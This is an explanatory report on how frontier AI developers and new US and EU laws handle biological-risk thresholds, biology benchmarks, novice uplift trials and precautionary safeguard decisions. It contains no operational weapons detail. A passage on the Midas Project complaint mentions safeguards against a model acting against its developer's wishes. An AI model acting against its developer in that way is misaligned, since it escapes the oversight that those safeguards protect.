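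A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a false statement, or fails to comply with its own framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

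SB 53 penalises large developers for breaching their own frameworks, which gives legal force to promises that had been voluntary. If a developer promises in its framework to explain each deployment decision, failing to do so could be a violation, even though SB 53 doesn't require the explanation. But OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements and keeps its promises about public disclosure in the older Preparedness Framework, so it might argue that those promises are not part of the framework the law refers to.

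In February 2026, in an early complaint under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards are meant to protect against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. The framework calls for them at the High level for large-scale internal deployment, but an adjacent passage describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" an ability to act independently for long periods. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model had both abilities, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The allegation is not a legal finding, and a watchdog can't bring a case itself. The dispute illustrates how loose wording in a framework can make a developer's obligation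 to follow it unclear, and biological thresholds contain plenty of loose wording too.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. It adopted the same $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

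The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, follows California's requirements for thresholds and transparency reports almost word for word, but it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds and the other subjects in its framework. A vague statement that the company uses thresholds would be harder to defend in New York than in California. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and a section of the act covers rulemaking power, so the state may be able to clarify what a good summary contains.

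The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count as a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A biotechnology firm that puts its own interface on a general-purpose chatbot therefore does not have to produce its own report on the chatbot's biological abilities.

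Illinois added a requirement for independent audits in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the annual audit, begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage figures as the Californian law.

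The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed would require large developers to publish a framework with the same provision on thresholds from 1 January 2028. Their transparency reports would have to contain the same summaries of assessments and results as in California, but in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Penalties would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

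Under the same version, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of published documents, and could therefore discover that a company had reached a determination and left it out of the model card. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of that report within 30 days. Because the audit is about compliance with the law, an auditor could find a company fully compliant without asking whether its biological threshold was set at the right level.

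### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, falls into this category. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published a month earlier, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act. The European Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

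In the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to define "systemic risk tiers" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company whose models have all passed its only biological threshold must therefore define a higher one, so that it still has a threshold against which to measure further progress.

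The chapter also requires a Safety and Security Model Report, which is easy to confuse with a model card. The developer submits this report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the developer's assessment and justify its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable. Of all the instruments, this one requires a determination most directly, but the report is written for the regulator.

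The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a thorough argument about biological risk but publish only a thin model card for the same model. Readers of a thin card cannot conclude that no such argument exists, but they cannot evaluate it either.

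### Would scores without a determination be enough?

Suppose Larkfield releases Heron in February 2028, when all three state laws should be fully in force. Larkfield has revenues above $500 million, trained Heron with more than 10²⁶ operations, and has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. Its public framework contains its capability threshold and the same disclosure promises as OpenAI's. The model card gives the basic facts the states require and reports that Heron scored 71% on the troubleshooting test, compared with 40% for virologists. It leaves out the indicative threshold of 60% and Larkfield's decision to treat Heron as having reached the capability threshold.

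| Source of expectation | Must a threshold exist? | Must it be public? | Must the developer state whether the model reached it? | Is Larkfield's card enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Implied, with no date or document specified | Doubtful, unless Larkfield discloses the outcome elsewhere |
| Larkfield's own framework | Yes | Yes | Implied by the promise to explain the decision to deploy | No |
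| EU Code | Yes | In summary, where necessary | Yes, to the AI Office | The card does not settle it, because the Model Report is a separate document |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, for large developers | Yes | A summary of assessment results | Probably not |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, for large developers | Yes, "in detail" | A summary of assessment results | Probably not |
| SB 315 (Illinois, Senate text) | Yes, for large developers | Yes | A machine-readable summary of assessment results | Probably not |

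The entries for the state laws depend on what "results" means. Larkfield could argue that test scores are results in the ordinary sense. Legislators asked only for summaries, did not use the word "determination", and in California chose a light approach. If they had wanted a yes-or-no answer on each threshold, they could have asked for one.

The opposing argument is stronger. The laws call for the results of catastrophic risk assessments. A 71% score on a troubleshooting test measures ability, and Larkfield used it as one piece of evidence in such an assessment. The assessment ended with the decision to treat Heron as having reached the threshold, so a summary without that decision leaves out the result. Larkfield must also summarise the other steps it took under its framework, including the filters and user vetting it added because of the decision. It would struggle to describe those steps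 accurately without revealing why it took them.

Larkfield could not easily rely on the right to redact either, because stating that Heron has reached the threshold would not help an attacker much, though a detailed account of which laboratory problems it can solve might. If Larkfield did redact something, it would have to say so and, as far as it safely could, explain why.

If Larkfield's revenues were $400 million, it would still have to publish the basic facts about Heron under the three state laws, but it would not need a framework, a threshold or any biology results, such as its table of scores. Its EU duties would not shrink in the same way, because the presumption of systemic risk depends on computation, not revenue.

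A large developer could fix the card's main defect by adding one sentence: "We are treating Heron as having reached our biological capability threshold." It would also need to summarise its assessment, its use of outside evaluators and its safeguards, but the state laws do not require the 60% figure, the test questions or an argument detailed enough for a specialist to check. Voluntary reporting standards such as STREAM call for considerably more disclosure.

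## What can a biology benchmark score show about misuse?

Many of the biology results in model cards are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark, so a developer can run it cheaply on every new model and compare the scores with other companies'. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI of testing at eight AI companies, Ho and Berg (2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

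A low score can help to rule out a danger, but a high score proves much less.

### What the tests ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests factual knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. To avoid publishing a manual for attackers, they asked about knowledge that leads to the most dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it. They say that most of the material on building a pathogen is readily available online to a low-skilled person. Ho and Berg think many of the questions are more like a science quiz than a real task.

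LAB-Bench covers work that biologists do. FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, built it to see whether models could assist professional researchers, not to measure danger. In one part, ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that FutureHouse introduced into a published protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment). Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another part, Cloning Scenarios, describes experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA and asks about the result, such as the length of the final strand. Experts typically need specialised software and 10 minutes to an hour to answer each of these questions.

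BioLP-bench, by a different author, also tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post from 2024, compares its results with those for LAB-Bench.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the closest of these tests to the work of making a virus. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, developed it to measure how well models troubleshoot complex virology experiments. Its questions often depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. SecureBio intended the answers not to be available on the internet. Many questions also include an image.

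| Test | What the model must do | Experts' score | A model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in an altered protocol | About 79% | 81% (o1-preview, 2024) |
| Cloning Scenarios | Work out the result of a DNA experiment | 60% | 39% (o1-preview, 2024) |
| BioLP-bench | Troubleshoot a laboratory protocol | 38% | 36% (o1-preview, 2024) |
| VCT | Troubleshoot a virology experiment | 21.6% | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026) |

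The 2024 scores come from an early OpenAI reasoning model and understate what current models can do. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish better models from worse ones.

VCT scores have continued to rise. The best score in June 2025 was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026), and about the same on a revised version of the test that makes it harder to find answers by a shortcut. But it did worse than earlier models on two other SecureBio tests, one of molecular biology and one of highly specialised knowledge, and SecureBio saw mixed changes instead of a distinct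 jump in ability.

### How the scoring changes the result

Percentage scores from different tests are hard to compare. o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on BioLP-bench, but it was close to the experts on both, so BioLP-bench may be about twice as hard. That would not explain why an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored similarly on ProtocolQA, at 48% and 53%, but scored 7% and 17% on BioLP-bench. BioLP-bench's author wrote in a comment on the blog post that nobody knows what causes the discrepancy and that the tests may not measure what people think they do. The experts also differed, since BioLP-bench used graduate students and LAB-Bench used scientists with doctorates.

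The answer format also affects the score. VCT questions come in single-choice, free-text and "multiple-response" versions. In the multiple-response version, the model must select all the correct statements from a list and no others. SecureBio recommends this version and used it for the expert baseline. With five statements there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to mark the list, so a random guess has about a 3% chance of being right, compared with 25% on a WMDP question.

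The multiple-response format can also separate models that look alike on an easier version. Suppose one model judges each statement correctly 81% of the time and another 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the first gets all five statements right on 35% of questions (0.81⁵) and the second on 44% (0.85⁵). The two could easily tie on a single-choice version, which only requires recognising the best answer. Ho and Berg note that VCT's single-choice and free-text versions are easier for models. A developer that reports a single-choice score beside the experts' multiple-response score would therefore make its model look more capable, relative to the experts, than it is.

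Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20 would score 50% if refusals count as wrong, 62.5% if they are excluded, and 70% if they count as correct. SecureBio excludes them, and it measured its main VCT score for GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's biological filters turned off. The 61% score therefore shows how well the model does on questions it answers, not how much help an ordinary user could get from the public product.

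"Saturated" can mean that models have exceeded the expert baseline or that scores have little room left to improve. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models described VCT as saturated in the first sense. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since no model had reached 50% at the time. Later scores have shown that there was plenty of room for improvement.

A model that scores above the expert baseline does not necessarily have dangerous ability. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except chatbots and colleagues. In a laboratory, they could ask colleagues or repeat the experiment with one thing changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every human expert on each of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the SecureBio scientists who questioned it at length found that people had to make up for its limited judgement.

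### When a low score rules out a danger

According to the 2024 blog post, a rule-out argument works only if the test is clearly easier than the real task, in this case helping a novice to make a weapon, and the model clearly fails the test.

Failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. For example, before testing a new model, Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, thinks there is a 20% chance that the model could guide a novice through the work. A model with this ability would pass Larkfield's easy test 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass 70% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to (0.2 × 0.02) ÷ (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 1.6%. If it passes, the chance rises only to (0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 26%.

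A harder test reverses the pattern. Suppose capable models pass it 60% of the time and other models 10% of the time. A pass raises the chance that the model is capable from 20% to 60%, while a failure lowers it only to 10%. Larkfield should therefore choose an easy test to show that the model is safe and a hard one to find out whether it is dangerous.

Li and colleagues make the same point about WMDP. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to build a weapon.

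OpenAI's case for o1-preview shows how difficult it is to meet both conditions. The company said that the model could not meaningfully help novices, because making a biological threat takes laboratory skills that a model cannot replace, and cited three multiple-choice tests. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* finds a problem with each of them:

- ProtocolQA was easy enough for a rule-out argument, but o1-preview did about as well as experts.
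- On an unpublished test of tacit knowledge about pathogens, a near-final version of the model scored 69%. OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers could not tell whether this was a failure.
- On Cloning Scenarios the model scored well below experts. But this test may be harder than helping a novice, since some biological and chemical threats involve no DNA cloning at all.

The last result was also imprecise because Cloning Scenarios has only 41 questions. A score of 39% on it has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

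A failure must also reflect the model's limits rather than how it was tested. The same post cites a Google security team that raised a model's score on one cyberattack benchmark from 5–25% to 75–100%, largely by giving it debugging tools. But when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview software for working with DNA, the software had no clear effect on the model's Cloning Scenarios score. A developer can't know whether tools will help without trying them, so a low score supports a rule-out argument only after a serious effort to raise it.

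GPT-6.2 Astra scores nearly three times the expert average on VCT, so OpenAI could not use that test to rule anything out. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, another blog post from 2024, predicted this difficulty. Developers replace each test their models pass with a harder one, and models may pass them all while people still disagree about whether the models are dangerous. The post proposes a much more demanding test, in which non-experts would each get $50,000 and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would work with AI and half with only the internet.

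### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues carried out part of that proposal in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs), and 76 to use only the internet. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters turned off. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders but had no authority over the design.

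The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues gave them objectives but no protocols, and an inventory that included irrelevant materials. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a type common in gene therapy. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

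Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but nine successes are far too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or 0.65, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.2 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62.

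The trial's results are therefore compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. In the earlier example, Larkfield's chatbot Heron raised the success rate from 4% to 9%, a ratio of 2.25. This trial could not reliably have detected an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have found a significant result only about 36% of the time. They had designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the work proved much harder.

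Other results were more favourable to chatbots. In the chatbot group, 69% kept cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out those who dropped out. The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

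Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result. It still suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

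The chatbots that participants used included o3, which scored about twice as high as experts on VCT, but they did not clearly increase the number of novices who finished. The chatbots gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Participants who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

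The trial may understate what a determined attacker could achieve today, because participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, could not study at home, and mostly used models that are now several generations old. It may also overstate what an attacker could achieve, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention, or combine all the steps into one project.

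### Uplift on computer tasks and written plans

Chatbots made a much larger difference when novices could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, including VCT, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with chatbots. They report a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which appears to be a ratio of odds rather than accuracies. Novices with chatbots outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

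Many of the models were the same as in the laboratory trial, so newer technology does not explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, suggests that chatbots may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This seems right, though the studies also measured success differently. A novice can copy a chatbot's answer into a test without understanding it, but in the laboratory they must still keep the cells alive. Chatbots working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests the novices sometimes rejected or spoiled good answers.

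Some of these tests had few participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one task each. The large improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but people with other backgrounds might benefit more or less.

Other researchers have asked novices to write plans for an attack, which is cheaper than laboratory work and covers more of the stages. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, run at Amazon with the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The participants who wrote the biological plans had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some used the model being tested from the start, while others used only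 a search engine, and some of the search-engine group then revised their plans with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons. In other areas, including biology, specialists sometimes judged the instructions in the model-assisted plans to be as good as an expert's, but the plans did not improve enough on the comparison group's to meet the study's criteria. A card that reported only the quality of the model's instructions would have been more alarming than one that reported uplift. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models substantially improved plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but it used different models, tasks and grading, so the two results do not contradict each other.

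A developer may also want to know whether its model would help attackers more than one they can already obtain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 features they would need to work in a laboratory. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

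### Epoch AI's critique and the replies

Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that AI companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real work, and developers disclosed too little about most of their other tests for outsiders to know what they measured. The need to withhold dangerous details explains some of this secrecy, but it does not explain, for example, why developers failed to give the range of possible scores.

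Ho and Berg did not dismiss the danger, since the tests made it plausible that chatbots could help amateurs and none ruled it out. They regarded VCT as much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it is difficult and focuses on practical knowledge relevant to making viruses. A high VCT score gives anyone who thought chatbots lacked such knowledge a good reason to worry more.

Sceptics reply that the remaining obstacles are physical. One is manual skill, which comes only from practice and which no written question can test. Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate its importance, since virologists do not seem to consider it a much bigger obstacle than several others. The laboratory trial that followed partly supports both views. Very few novices completed the whole sequence, even with chatbots. But more than half of those with only the internet learned to keep human cells alive, which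 experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. At least some manual skills seem easier to learn alone than sceptics assume.

Another obstacle is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange without anyone noticing. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not test this obstacle, because they supplied the laboratory. People who are more worried about the risk reply that many people already have access to a laboratory, and that some attacks may not need one. Tests also tend to neglect what happens after production. A SecureBio researcher told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work, though chatbots can already be quite useful for logistics.

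SecureBio does not expect any one benchmark to cover all this. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, its representative explains that each test should measure one specific capability. This is a fair defence of VCT as a test of troubleshooting, but somebody still has to work out how the separate abilities combine, because a set of excellent scores does not show this.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and realistic experiments with proper comparison groups. It warns governments against relying on or requiring tests that lack a sound method. Ho and Berg also want laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, since running one for every new model might cost too much. Such trials also take time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by the end of 2026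 OpenAI had released several newer models. A developer deciding whether to release a new model will usually have benchmark scores for it, but laboratory evidence only for older models.

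## How do developers justify saying a threshold may have been reached?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a new model might have reached the company's first serious biological threshold, the one for helping people with little training or few resources. Each company argued that it could no longer show that its model was below the threshold and that this was reason enough for stronger safeguards, but none claimed that its model had reached the threshold.

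### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on the company. It had to add safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if it had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below one (*Activating ASL3 Protections*). The company had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below CBRN-3, its threshold for helping people with a basic scientific background. But that model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to give its next leading model the ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It wanted to be ready and expected the first version of the safeguards to need repairs.

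That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The most direct evidence about it came from the trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models, each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through outside contractors, and biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. People with only the internet scored 25% on average (±13 points), those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13), and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11). The card reports this as an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

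Anthropic had said that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below both levels, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the model having reached the threshold.

This was reasonable given the size of the groups. If each group had nine people and the ±13 points are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 times, which includes the 2.8 limit. If the comparison group had scored slightly lower, at 20%, the other group's 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15 times, which is above the limit.

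The upper level is harder to defend. Ho and Berg point out that five times 25% is 125%, which nobody could score unless the grading allowed more than full marks. Anthropic's alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would require 105% if it means the difference between the average scores. The trial could therefore help to show that a model was safe, but perhaps not that it was dangerous. Ho and Berg also criticise Anthropic for not explaining where the levels came from.

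Anthropic was still unusually open about this kind of evidence. In July 2025, it was the only one of seven developers with such a trial listed in *Human uplift trials* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

Anthropic also compared the two models on several other tests.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
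| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% is a sign that it is present | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| VCT (troubleshooting virology experiments) | The experts' average, 22.1% | Reached | Reached |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Not reached |
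| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A complete, workable design | Not reached | Not reached |

Anthropic describes most of its tests as rule-out tests. Under a strict reading of that term, failing any one of them would have shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and it failed three. Anthropic evidently did not consider all of these abilities essential to an attacker. That seems right for the part of LAB-Bench that Opus 4 failed, which tests the reading of scientific figures, and Anthropic considered the grading of the weapons questions unreliable. But these tests are weak as rule-out tests if failing them doesn't show that a model is below the threshold.

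Anthropic also used judgment in applying its thresholds to Sonnet 4. The model's scores on the virology tasks fell in the range where Anthropic says more evaluation is needed, but the company concluded that it was below CBRN-3. Anthropic based this on all the evidence together, including three days of questioning by Deloitte's specialists. The specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

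Anthropic's documents describe the outcome in two ways. The system card lists the ASL-3 safeguards as "required" for Opus 4, while the separate report on the safeguards says Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed them. Both can be true under a policy that requires safeguards until the company has shown that a model is well below the threshold, but readers can easily miss the distinction. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' cards recorded Opus 4 as "classified as requiring" ASL-3 and did not mention the doubt. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* was more careful, reporting the view of Anthropic's chief scientist that the newest models "might" be able to help would-be terrorists.

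### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can search the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first model OpenAI classified as High for biology, according to a statement by Boaz Barak of OpenAI in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, the company says it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

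OpenAI argued mainly that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together take a model across the High threshold. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the new one was a little better. This argument fits OpenAI's practice of comparing models with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so that small gains add up.

The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, though all of them beat the average human score. It scored higher than any earlier model on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio found it about as capable as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, except at finding and combining several sources. On those tasks, it answered 4 of 10 very difficult questions, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio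 had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random set.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The specialists expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields the most, because these people already had laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set a fairly experienced person back months. But the specialists worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Their assessment supports the view that the model was useful to somebody dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that the model was useful to the novices in OpenAI's definition.

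The cumulative argument also does not explain why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI never explained why o3 did not provide meaningful uplift. If the two models were nearly equal, either o3 should have been treated the same way or the agent's skill at searching made the difference. SecureBio's results give some support to the second explanation. OpenAI could have avoided the question by stating which result would have been enough.

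OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-5, which it released in August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reports no definitive evidence and describes the model as still "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI treated the reasoning version as High mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. The test results gave little reason to treat GPT-5 as more dangerous than o3. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5 scored 41.4% on VCT and o3 scored 42.0%, and SecureBio's specialists found the two broadly similar. On OpenAI's new troubleshooting test, GPT-5 led o3 by one percentage point.

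This is a sensible reason to install safeguards, and Anthropic had a similar one for Opus 4. But it concerns OpenAI's plans for future models, so the "High" label is less informative about GPT-5's danger than it seems.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind sets a warning level, called an alert threshold, below each of its critical capability levels to catch models that might reach the critical level before their next assessment. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), the company reports that this enhanced reasoning model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it added safeguards as a precaution.

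Google based this judgement on multiple-choice tests, on which Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model, and on open-ended questions graded by specialists. Its open-ended answers were often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. The model gave uplift at some stages of some routes to harm, but Google stressed that a real attack requires restricted materials, specialised skills and many steps that can fail.

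The separate warning level makes Google's position clearer than a plain "High" would, because the card distinguishes a warning from a conclusion. But outsiders could not check the warning. Google's summary gives exact counts for cybersecurity, such as 73 of 76 easy challenges solved, but describes the weapons results only in words. Google also withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

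### The precautionary argument

Put together, the companies' reasons amount to this argument for a precautionary classification:

1. The tests that used to show that a model was safe no longer do so, because new models pass too many of them.
2. Better tests take too long to finish before a release.
3. It is much worse to leave a dangerous model unprotected than to protect a harmless one.
4. Suitable safeguards exist and would make the remaining risk acceptable.
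5. The developer should therefore release the model with those safeguards now, and continue to study it.

The claim about old tests is well supported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on VCT when Anthropic judged it to be safely below CBRN-3, so a later model's success on that test could not show that it was also below the threshold. The claim about time is supported by Anthropic's own experience. It reports that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold. Laboratory trials such as the one with 153 novices also take many months.

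The argument depends mostly on the claim about the consequences of error. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though the company could not be sure they were needed. Anthropic found that its filters would moderately increase computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions. These are real drawbacks, but a company can reverse them by switching the filters off.

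Suppose Larkfield expects $2 billion of harm if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, after allowing for how rare attacks are. Safeguards would cost $20 million and prevent half of that harm. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worthwhile when *p* × 0.5 × $2 billion exceeds $20 million, or when *p* is above 2%. Larkfield can therefore be right to add safeguards even if it thinks its model is probably harmless. If the expected harm were only $50 million, *p* would have to exceed 80%. People who accept every test result can still disagree about the safeguards because they disagree about the size of the threat.

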